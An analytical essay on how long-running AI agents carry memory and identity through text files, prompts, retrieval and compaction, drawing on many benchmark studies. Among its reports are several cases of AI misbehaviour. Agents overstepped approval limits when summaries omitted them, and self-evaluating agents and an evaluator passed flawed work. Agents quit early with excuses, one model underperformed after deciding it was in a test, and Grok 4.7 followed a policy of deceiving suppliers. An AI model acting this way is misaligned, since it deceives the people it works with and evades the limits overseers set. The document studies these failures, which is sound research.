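A longer stretch raises the strong score because it gives the agent more chances to have all the pieces in view at once. The agent might have all ten in view while it writes a progress report, then lose the promise before it picks the next table, and the stretch would still count as a success. Perrier and Bennett warn that the choice of stretch matters and suggest that it could match a single decision. But if the stretch is only the deciding step, the two scores are equal.

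The useful number for a developer is the share of decisions at which all the *relevant* pieces were active. The agent can copy the suppliers table without knowing about the billing promise, but the promise's absence at that step would still lower a strong score over short stretches.

Real pieces also don't appear independently of each other. If all ten are in one file that the scaffold loads at 90% of steps, all ten are present at 90% of steps. If the scaffold selects only six entries at a time, as it did for the puzzle-solving agent, the ten are never all present at once.

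### Fetching pieces on demand

Perrier and Bennett generalise that last case. If an agent can have at most c pieces active at once and its identity has more than c pieces, its strong score is zero. For pieces that exist only as text in the context window, c is at most the window's length divided by the length of the shortest piece. A million-token window could hold 20,000 pieces of 50 tokens, so this limit rarely matters now unless the scaffold sets a much lower one, as Hermes does for its notes.

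Retrieval cannot lower the weak score if the scaffold fetches every missing piece during the stretch and removes nothing to make room. Few real systems meet those conditions, because they usually search for text that resembles the current request. For example, a request to copy the next table doesn't much resemble a promise to the finance manager, so the search may miss the promise.

The strong score can fall even when retrieval works as intended. Perrier and Bennett's example is an agent whose prompt always contains a short block with every piece in it. A new retrieval system then adds long passages to the same window, which push part of the block out or draw the model's attention away from it. A scaffold can prevent the first problem by fixing the block in place, but in the second the text is still there and the model fails to use it.

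Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, measured a similar gap using questions about 609 news articles. Each question needed two to four facts from different articles. When the search system returned ten passages, they contained at least one needed fact for 82% of questions, but every needed fact for only 19%. On a sample of the questions, GPT-5 answered 60% correctly from ten passages and 86% when it received all the right articles mixed with 20 others. The comparison is unfair because the researchers had already found the right articles for the second test. In another test, with two facts hidden in a million characters of text, the search had to return about 217,000 characters to be sure of including both.

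Perrier and Bennett also compare types of scaffold. They predict, but have not measured, that a model with only a prompt will do worst, retrieval and memory systems will do better, and an agent with a stateful controller will do best. A stateful controller is a program that keeps an explicit record of things such as goals and permissions. They also prove that correcting an agent by prompt can restore only the pieces that the prompt controls. For example, telling the migration agent that it may not delete anything doesn't change its database permissions. If four pieces have gone wrong and prompts can fix two, the agent recovers by half at most, however well it describes the correction.

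### Keeping everything in the prompt

An obvious remedy is to put every piece in every prompt. *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (Menon, 2026) describes an open-source system, soul.py, whose first version did this with its whole identity file and memory log. A short identity file can fit in every prompt, but the log grew with each exchange and would eventually have outgrown the context window, so later versions fetch only a few relevant entries for most questions.

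A long prompt can also make facts harder to find. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked models about single facts in an invented encyclopedia. Recall was nearly perfect up to 64,000 tokens. At about 512,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 5 answered 67 to 87% of questions correctly, depending on the text's format. In one format, three quarters of its wrong answers were statements that it had too little information, although the fact was in the text.

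Standing rules are harder for a model to handle than facts, because it has to follow all of them at once. Eliav also asked five models to write short essays that followed 10 to 160 rules, such as a required first word or a forbidden word, and checked the essays with a program. The table shows the share of essays that followed every rule.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
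| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |

If Sonnet 5 had followed each rule independently and equally well, its 94% with ten rules would imply 77% with forty. The rules must have interfered with one another. This may be partly because a short essay has little room for dozens of required words, so a list of unrelated facts about an agent would probably cause less interference.

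*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) measures how often a model follows each instruction, which resembles the weak score, and how often it follows all of them, which resembles the strong score. Older models followed most individual instructions, but in one comparison the share of answers that followed all of them fell from 57% with five instructions to 21% with ten. Real agents' prompts already contain many instructions. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) cites a test in which the best model fully followed fewer than 30% of instructions from real agent applications.

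### In view and still not followed

In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) directly compared permanent and retrieved rules. They took corrections that users had given to coding agents, such as an instruction to clean up temporary files, and tested whether six models followed them in 19 later tasks with 29 checks.

| What the agent received | Checks passed |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Past corrections retrieved by Mem0, a memory system | 42.5% |
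| All the rules, in the prompt | 55.0% |
| Only the rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| Relevant rules, plus explicit checks during the work | 70.1% |

The agents did better with all the rules in the prompt than with retrieval, and removing the irrelevant rules didn't help, so this list was apparently not too long. But they still failed 45% of the checks with every rule in view. Some repeated a rule in their plan and then didn't follow it. With so few checks, small differences mean little, but reviewing the agents' work improved results by 16 points. A scaffold that compares each action with the promise about billing might therefore work better than one that only displays the promise.

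Models can also restate a rule correctly while breaking it. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) had seven models draft research proposals under five to eight hard constraints, while a simulated user kept asking for something more novel or one more component. The constraints stayed in the context window, and the models restated them with 97.3% accuracy. Yet, as judged by Claude Opus 4.6, the share of proposals that failed a constraint the model had just restated ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. Most of these proposals stretched a constraint rather than plainly breaking it. Human raters found outright violations in 7.7% of proposals written in one go and 36.6% of those written under pressure.

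Still, whether a limit is in view can determine whether an agent respects it. In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents worked from summaries of their earlier work. In one task, an agent had to restore a failed service and could return it to an earlier version only after the release owner approved. Agents never overstepped their limits when the summary included them, but did so in 87% of runs when it left them out. A single limit on the action the agent is considering is probably easier to apply than a list of constraints on a plan that a user keeps asking to enlarge.

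Making a rule more prominent can help models follow it. Kutomanov cites an experiment in which repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised the share that models fulfilled by 22.3 percentage points. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026), more prominent instructions improved compliance by 13 to 21% when the prompt included a long text. In the same experiments, prohibitions held up well, and models mostly forgot things they had to do at the end of an answer. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports the opposite for conversations of many turns, where models became less likely to obey prohibitions but kept performing required actions. One possible reason is that an agent that keeps performing a required action sees examples of it in its earlier messages, whereas obeying a ban leaves no examples. The same weakening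 could affect the billing promise, which is a ban that has to last for two days.

### Combining scattered facts

Models can do worse when the pieces arrive over several turns, even if all of them end up in the context window. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, gave models the same task instructions either all at once or one piece per turn. GPT-4o scored 93.0 with the original instruction, 90.9 with the pieces in a single list, and 59.1 with the pieces spread over a conversation. Models tended to guess at missing details early and then stick to their guesses. Repeating all the pieces at the end raised the score only to 76.6. These models are old, and *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training small open models recovered 75 to 100% of the loss.

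Newer models can often combine facts that are far apart. When Banerjee and colleagues hid two facts among up to a million characters of unrelated statements, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98% of questions that needed both. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), leading models such as GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 generally did well on inputs of about 128,000 tokens, but their performance collapsed when the researchers made the questions harder.

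One experiment is also relevant to whether models would integrate knowledge better if it were in their weights. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) asked three open models questions that chain several facts, such as "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning.

| Facts to combine | Facts in the prompt | Facts only in the weights |
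|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 37–64% |
| 3 | At least 94% | – |
| 6 | 4–29% | 2–6% |

The researchers had checked that the models could recall each fact they needed. So storing facts in the weights doesn't by itself integrate them, and for short chains, putting them in the prompt worked much better. These were facts about the world, though, and training a network to use a model of itself to guide its behavior might connect its knowledge more closely.

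A model that reasons in writing can combine two facts, write down the result, and combine that with a third, so the original pieces don't all have to be in view at the end. Suppose that on Monday, with the promise in front of it, the agent takes billing off Tuesday's list of tables. On Tuesday it can keep the promise just by following the list. Perrier and Bennett call co-instantiation "necessary (though not sufficient)" for the pieces to govern behaviour jointly. They could still be right if the shortened list counts as a form of the promise, but then the test depends heavily on how the developer defines each piece. The lists can also go out of date. If finance postpones the invoices to Thursday, an agent that sees only the lists can't work out that Wednesday's list needs to change.

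### Measuring it on a real agent

Perrier and Bennett leave measurement to future work, and nobody seems to have published either score for a real agent. The closest attempt is *Measuring What Persists* (2026), a study of a working research agent called Ada, which also contributed to the research. Ada's scaffold loads a card with the agent's identity and eleven values at every session. The study measures how the card affects Ada's answers to seven test questions, but not which pieces are active when Ada acts.

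Measuring this should be simple when the pieces are plain text, because the scaffold already assembles every prompt and could log what each one contains. Each time the migration agent starts copying a table, the scaffold could record whether the billing promise was in the prompt and whether the agent kept it. If the agent broke the promise only when it was missing from the prompt, the company should fix how notes are loaded. If the agent broke it even with the promise in view, the company would need a check that blocks the copy.

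## Do written self-descriptions still work as tasks get longer?

So far they do, at least for software. In early 2026, sixteen agents spent two weeks writing a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form computers can run. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions, and in each one the agent started with no knowledge of the project except what it found in files. But the same kind of file works much better for some models than for others, and developers have been removing parts of their scaffolds as models improve. Text may be enough, with newer models reading it better, or the models may now do work that the text and the scaffold used to do.

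### Working in shifts

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares a long project to one staffed by engineers who work in shifts and remember nothing of the previous shift. Given only a short request, such as to build a copy of Anthropic's chat website, Claude Opus 4.5 failed in two ways, even with compaction. It tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature, then had to guess in the next session what had happened. Later in a project, it would start a new session, see that a lot already worked, and declare the whole job done.

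Anthropic's remedy was mostly text. One session, with its own prompt, sets up the project before the others start. It writes

- a feature list, with over 200 entries for the chat website, each marked as failing at first
- a progress file, where every session logs what it did
- a script that starts the application
- a first entry in Git, a program that keeps earlier versions of the files.

Every later session follows the same routine. Prabaker and Wilson (2026) describe it in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, drawing on their work at Anthropic.

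1. Find the working folder and read the progress file.
2. Run the script and a quick test, to check that the application still works.
3. Pick one feature that is still marked as failing.
4. Build it and try it out in a browser.
5. If it works, save the new version in Git and mark the feature as passing.
6. If any features remain, start a new session with an empty context window.

With the list, a session doesn't have to judge from appearances whether the project is finished. The one-feature rule makes a session less likely to run out of context partway through a feature. Anthropic keeps the list in JSON, a strict data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary notes. The migration agent's list could have forty entries, one per table, and the agent could mark each as passing only when the table's rows match on the two servers.

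For the handover, Prabaker recommends a dated log of what the agent tried and whether it worked, plus a general description of the project and its files. Failed attempts are especially worth recording because, as Mishra-Sharma (2026) warns in *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, later sessions will otherwise repeat them.

A detailed plan can also do harm if it is wrong. Wilson said the early feature lists could force later sessions to carry out mistaken design decisions. In a newer scaffold, the planning agent therefore describes what the product should do and leaves most technical choices to the agents that build it.

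### Who decides that a feature works?

The routine depends on the agent judging its own work honestly. In *Harness design for long-running application development* (March 2026), Anthropic reports that agents tend to praise their own work even when it is plainly mediocre. In the newer scaffold, a separate agent, the evaluator, judges the work by clicking through the running application as a user would. Before each stretch of work, the builder and the evaluator agree in writing on what counts as done. They agreed on 27 criteria for one part of a program for making video games.

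Anthropic compared this scaffold with a single agent, using Opus 4.5 and the same short request for the game-making program. The single agent's program looked finished, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the keyboard. The full scaffold produced a game that people could play, at over 20 times the cost. Each setup was run only once, and the full scaffold also had a planner, so the evaluator may not account for all of the improvement.

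The evaluator was not reliable at first either. It found real faults, then reasoned that it should approve the work anyway, and Anthropic had to revise the evaluator's instructions several times. Prabaker's team also tried showing the evaluator the builder's reasoning, but decided against it because the evaluator could pick up the builder's mistaken confidence. A memory file could have the same effect. If the migration agent writes a confident explanation of why the customer table is done, Tuesday's session may be less likely to check the table.

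### Compaction and resets

When a session fills its context window, the scaffold can compact the history into a summary or reset by starting a new session with a written handover. The clean start helped with Claude Sonnet 4.5's context anxiety, but a reset takes extra time and tokens, and the new session has only the information in the handover. Compaction keeps the session going, but Prabaker and Wilson warn that the summaries lose information and can drift from what happened.

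Losses can build up when each summary is made from the one before. Suppose each compaction keeps a given fact with probability *r*. The chance that the fact is still there after *n* compactions is

*r*ⁿ.

If *r* is 95%, the chance is 60% after ten compactions and 8% after fifty. A line in a permanent file doesn't decay like this. If each session has a 95% chance of reading the line, the fiftieth session still has a 95% chance, and a session that misses it doesn't remove it for the next one. (The 95% is invented, and a good summary would keep important facts more reliably than trivial ones.)

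Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* notes that it is hard to know which facts later steps will need. Its scaffold therefore keeps a complete log outside the context window, and the agent can reread any part of it, such as the events just before a particular action. The agent can use the log to repair a bad summary, but only if it suspects that something is missing. If Monday's summary leaves out the promise about the billing table, the agent has no particular reason to search the log for promises on Tuesday.

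A scaffold can also carry forward the model's private reasoning. Willison reports that with the standard scaffold for ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test that uses interactive puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. With OpenAI's own scaffold, it scored 99.9% and cost less ($19,000 against $26,000). OpenAI's scaffold preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form that outsiders can't read, and compacts long conversations. Because the model was the same, the 37-point gain must come from the scaffold, but it isn't clear how much is due to the preserved reasoning and how much to the compaction.

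### The same set-up with different models

Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* allows the reverse comparison, in which the scaffold stays the same and the model changes. It gives results for three models on BrowseComp's web research questions, all with the same compaction set-up.

| Model | Accuracy with compaction |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43%, whatever the compaction budget |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68% |
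| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84% |

A larger budget lets an agent work through more rounds of searching and summarising. Sonnet 4.5 gained nothing from this, so its summaries may have lost what it had found, or it may have failed to build on them. Anthropic says newer models gain more because they are better at choosing what to remember. They are probably also better at searching, so the 41-point difference probably reflects search skill as well as how well they write and use summaries. Researchers could separate the two by having Opus 4.6 continue from Sonnet 4.5's summaries, and Sonnet 4.5 continue from Opus 4.6's.

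Giving Sonnet 4.5 a memory folder raised its score from 60.4% to 67.2% on BrowseComp-Plus, a related test. Changing the model seems to have had a larger effect, though the two gains aren't strictly comparable because the tests differ.

Models also do better when they control what enters their context window. On BrowseComp, Opus 4.6 scored 45.3% when it received the full output of its tools and 61.6% when it could write code to filter that output first. Which lines of a web page matter depends on what the model is searching for, so a designer can't select them in advance.

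Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which a model can carry forward only notes and code. Each model practises a task five times with a simulated robot and then attempts it in ten new scenes, with different rooms and lighting. Researchers would also have to test the models without the notes to learn how much the notes contribute.

### Projects that take days or weeks

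The compiler is the longest of these software projects. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini used sixteen copies of Opus 4.6 and a very simple scaffold. Whenever a session ended, a loop started another in a fresh working environment. The agents kept files describing the project and its current status, and many also listed failed approaches when they were stuck on a bug.

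Carlini's sixteen agents avoided duplicating work by writing a small file for each task they took on. If two agents claimed the same task, Git made the second one choose another. The two migration agents that both read "I am copying the suppliers table" could do the same. This method stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, because compiling it was one enormous task. All sixteen ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this by using an existing compiler for most of the kernel's files, so that each agent could look for bugs in a different part.

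The finished compiler has 100,000 lines, cost just under $20,000 and can build a working version of Linux. Near the end, though, new features often broke old ones. A list of features doesn't show how they affect each other, and the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the list. With *n* features there are

*n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2

pairs, so a list of 200 has 19,900. Carlini added automatic tests that rejected changes that broke existing code. This reduced the need for any agent to understand all the connections, but didn't remove it, and new features still frequently caused damage.

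Some of the agents' mistakes were about themselves. One agent ran a command to stop every process of a certain type and accidentally stopped its own, which ended the loop. The agents also couldn't tell how much time had passed, and would spend hours on tests unless something stopped them. Carlini gave them an option to run only 1% or 10% of the tests. A clock in the prompt might also have helped, but the agent would still have had to judge whether three hours was too long.

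Mishra-Sharma had Opus 4.6 write a program that predicts the pattern of light left over from the Big Bang. This work is harder to divide among agents, because a small error early in the calculation affects everything after it. Over a few days, the agent came within 1% of an established program's results, though the goal was 0.1%. For a while, it tested its code with only one set of input values. Its progress file could have described those tests accurately and still led the agent to trust the code too much in later sessions.

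Mishra-Sharma also describes models that stop before finishing a job and give excuses, such as that it is getting late. That excuse makes sense for a tired person but not for an agent, and it may be another habit from training text. The remedy is a loop that prompts the agent to check whether it is done and sends it back to work, for example up to twenty times.

### A year with a vending machine

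Agents that write software can check much of their progress by running the code. A business agent also has to track orders, deliveries and agreements, which nobody can test this way. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and pays a daily fee. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million output tokens. A slide in Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2026) gives about 2,000 turns per run, compared with 175 or fewer for the other tests listed.

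In the original version of the test, agents often lost track of their own situation. The Decoder reports that every model had runs in which it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in a loop from which it rarely recovered. Typically, an agent believed an order had arrived when it hadn't, then repeated itself or gave up. This happened regardless of the size of the context window, so a lack of room was probably not the main cause. The agents needed to check their expectations against what was in storage and drop any that didn't match.

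Later models do much better. According to Andon Labs, the best ones use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of getting worse. But the second version of the benchmark also gave them better tools for notes and reminders, and made the business harder, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the models. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives the average balances below. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* quotes an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000.

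| Model | Average final balance | Share of the human estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |

Opus 5.5 made less money than Opus 5, although it did slightly better with its notes in Anthropic's database experiment. The difference in earnings is smaller than the margin of error Andon Labs gives for Opus 5, but it suggests that good notes about a database don't guarantee good trading. Profits also depend on negotiation, which has little to do with self-knowledge.

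The prompt describes Claude Fable 5.2 as Charles Paxton, an AI agent working for a company called Vendings and Stuff. The Chinese news item *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (新智元, 2026) reports that the model decided it was taking a test and even recalled details from the paper about that test. When a supplier went out of business, it suspected a set-up. It placed only small orders, negotiated weakly and came twelfth.

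The model was right that it was being tested, and the situation described in the prompt was fictional. We don't know whether the suspicion caused the poor trading, but an agent that thinks its customers aren't real has less reason to plan for them. A long task also gives a model more chances to notice that what it has been told about itself doesn't match what it sees. False self-descriptions may become harder to maintain as tasks get longer and models learn more about the tests people give them.

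Models have done worse so far at running real businesses. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* has models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google start their own. In December 2026, all fifteen listed businesses were losing money, with losses of $18 to $503 each, and they had made twelve sales in total. But the project is new, and a business can fail because of a bad idea even if the model running it remembers everything.

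### What developers have taken out

Anthropic's articles repeatedly warn that every part of a scaffold reflects an assumption that the model can't do something alone, and that this assumption can become outdated. The table includes changes to the scaffold of Claude Plays Pokémon, a public project in which Anthropic's models attempt *Pokémon Red*.

| Part of the scaffold | What it was for | What happened to it |
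|---|---|---|
| Context resets | Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped work too early | Anthropic dropped them with Opus 4.5 |
| Building one feature at a time | Earlier models lost the thread on long builds | Anthropic dropped it with Opus 4.6 |
| Evaluation after every stretch of work | The builder missed its own faults | With Opus 4.6, the evaluator waits until the build is finished |
| A second Claude that criticised the player | The player got stuck | Gone before Opus 4.7 finished the game |
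| Hints about the pictures and general advice | The player misread the screen and played badly | Gone before Opus 4.7 finished the game |
| Files on disk | Sessions and agents share no other memory | Still in use |

Prabaker said in a talk that the resets ended one model later, with Opus 4.6. Either way, developers removed rules about how agents should work but kept the place where agents write things down.

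When Anthropic first cut back its application-building scaffold drastically, it couldn't match its earlier results, so it went on to remove one part at a time. With the simpler version, Opus 4.6 worked coherently for over two hours on a program for making music, but the evaluator still found that the recording button did nothing and that users couldn't move audio clips. Anthropic concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost only when a task is near the limit of what the model can do alone.

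The Pokémon project also added features that let Opus 4.7 zoom in on the screen, save screenshots and enter longer sequences of button presses than earlier models could. The model finished the game in May 2026, mainly because it could finally see the floor switches in one cave. Without runs of the older models on the newer scaffold, we can't tell how much losing the critic and the hints would have hurt their performance.

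### Two ways to read this record

On one reading, text is enough for long tasks. The weights stayed fixed during each project, and all the agents' information about their own progress came from files. Better models get more out of those files for the same reason they get more out of a contract or a manual. Prabaker says the handover files are good enough for a person to continue the project with Claude Code, which supports this reading because that person has no learned model of the agent.

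The other interpretation is that the model now combines the information itself. Text can record that the migration is behind schedule, money is short and billing has to wait, but the model has to recognize that these facts conflict and change the plan. Earlier scaffolds did part of this work with fixed routines. For example, a scaffold that hands out one feature at a time determines what the agent attempts next. When developers remove that rule, the model has to choose the next task.

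The end of the resets partly supports the second reading. Sonnet 4.5 tended to stop too early, and Opus 4.5 did not, so training changed how the model managed its own limits. But Opus 4.5 may have lost only the tendency to rush, without getting better at estimating how much room it had left.

A model that manages its own memory can also do it badly. One viewer of the Pokémon project recalled that Opus 4.6 noted what a floor switch looked like, used the note to solve later puzzles, and then deleted it while tidying its memory. A fixed rule against deleting notes would have kept that one, but also hundreds of useless ones.

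### Why routines designed by people may not scale

Liu and van der Schaar give the most developed argument that agents should take over this work. An agent that learns across many tasks has to know what it can do, plan what to learn next, and judge whether its way of learning is working. They call these functions *extrinsic* if a routine designed by people controls them, and *intrinsic* if the agent does. Extrinsic routines have problems in two situations.

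- The tasks change. A routine that improves an agent's reasoning by checking its answers is little use for a skill with no answer key.
- The agent changes. A routine that suited a weaker agent can hold back a stronger one, as Anthropic found with its resets.

Liu and van der Schaar compare existing systems. In STaR, which trains a model on its own successful solutions, people decided which tasks came next, how the model learned and what counted as progress. Voyager, the Minecraft agent, chose its own next tasks and did better than with a curriculum written by experts, but it always learned the same way. Liu and van der Schaar acknowledge that a few examples don't establish the general claim, and call for systematic comparisons.

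The argument fits the record of scaffolds well. If a long project has hundreds of parts and thousands of possible interactions, nobody can write a rule for each. But the argument is about who is in control, not where the knowledge is kept. Voyager stores its skills as files outside the weights. An agent that decides what to write in its memory file and when to read it is partly intrinsic in this sense, but it still depends on text. So the argument is much stronger against fixed routines than against written self-descriptions.

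### What text still offers

Defenders of text can reply that it is easier to correct than weights, as Claude's false note about Mt. Moon was. If a mistaken belief about the customer table were in the weights, the operations manager couldn't fix it by editing a line.

Written records can also expose bad conduct. Andon Labs found that Grok 4.7 followed a written policy of deceiving its suppliers by hiding duplicate shipments. A supervisor who reads such a policy can delete it and investigate what led to it. Liu and van der Schaar accept much of this, and warn that agents left entirely to themselves could get caught in unproductive loops or develop values that people don't share. In one of their proposals, people set the goals and hard limits, the agent manages its learning within them, and tools let people trace the agent's decisions.

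But long tasks make auditing harder. A year of Vending-Bench produces at least 60 million tokens, or roughly 45 million words, which would take someone 3,000 hours to read at 250 words a minute. A supervisor could read only the notes, but Prabaker advises developers to read the full record when something goes wrong, because a summary can leave out the observation that made a bad action seem reasonable. Some of the record may be unreadable, such as the reasoning that GPT-6 Astra carried from one request to the next.

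If the second reading is right and the model does most of the selecting and reconciling, two models could act very differently on the same file. A manager who checked the file would then learn what the agent had been told, but much less about what it would do.

### What each reading predicts

Neither reading implies that the files will disappear, since training can't supply facts such as today's balance. The readings differ on what will go wrong as tasks grow from days to months, and on how to fix it.

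| | If text is enough | If the model does the integrating |
|---|---|---|
| Typical failure on a very long task | A note is missing, false or out of date | The notes are correct and in view, but the agent doesn't see what they imply together |
| What helps most | Better files, checks and searches | Training on long tasks |
| Two models that understand documents equally well, but only one has trained on long tasks | They do about equally well with the same files | The trained one does better, and its lead grows with the length of the task |
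| A change that affects many notes, such as a slower server | The agent copes if a note states the change clearly | Models differ widely in how many other notes they correct |

Comparing two models that read documents equally well would be the most informative, because it would separate skill with documents from skill at managing oneself. The BrowseComp results don't separate these skills, since Opus 4.6 is probably better than Sonnet 4.5 at both.

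A cheaper experiment would use the migration. Researchers could give several models the same correct files on Tuesday and note in one added line that the new server is half as fast as planned. They could then count how many of the affected entries each model revises before it copies the next table, and repeat the test with projects of 40, 400 and 4,000 tables. If text is enough, models that read equally well should revise about the same share of these entries, even on the largest project.
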